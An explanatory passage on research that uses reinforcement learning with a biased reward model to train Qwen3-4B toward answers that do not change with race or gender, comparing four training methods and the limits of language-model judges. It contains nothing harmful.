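|---|---|---|
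| Answers should be equivalent | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
| Answers should differ | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

The labels are value judgements about when demographic information matters, and the researchers call them contestable. But they are necessary, because a model that ignored gender entirely would give the wrong list of filmmakers.

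The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model was biased. It scored the same answer higher for a prompt describing a white person than for one describing a black person in 69 per cent of comparisons, and higher for a man than for a woman in 74 per cent. It also favoured answers that Qwen3-4B had written for the same prompt, which encourages Qwen3-4B to tailor its answers to each group.

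The most successful of their four training methods works as follows:

1. Sample answers to both prompts in a pair.
2. Take the answers to the prompt about a man and swap the gendered words, so that they refer to a woman.
3. Score these answers and the original answers about a woman under the same prompt.
4. Penalise the difference between the two average scores, then do the same in the other direction.

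Using the same prompt for both sets of answers removes the effect of any general preference the reward model has for one prompt. But equal averages are a weaker requirement than the study's definition, which requires similar distributions, and two answers that give different advice can receive the same score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but less invariant. The method above achieved similar helpfulness and the best invariance ratings. All four methods still left the model less invariant than it was before reinforcement learning.

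Another of the methods made the model's next-word probabilities similar under both prompts. It did well on a test with yes-or-no decisions but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the model described a champion of gender inclusion, but for a male executive it described general management tasks. Small differences in each word's probability had accumulated over a long answer.

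The invariance ratings come from three language models acting as judges. Each judge receives only one of the two answers in a pair and rates whether it would still be suitable if the prompt had the other demographic description. The ratings can therefore reveal stereotypes or unnecessary remarks about race and gender, but they don't directly measure whether the two sets of answers have the same distribution. If the model being tested consistently gave men detailed advice and women shorter but sensible advice, each answer could still get a good rating. The judges gave identical ratings 81 per cent of the time on the pairs that should have equivalent answers, but their agreement beyond chance was only fair, partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale.
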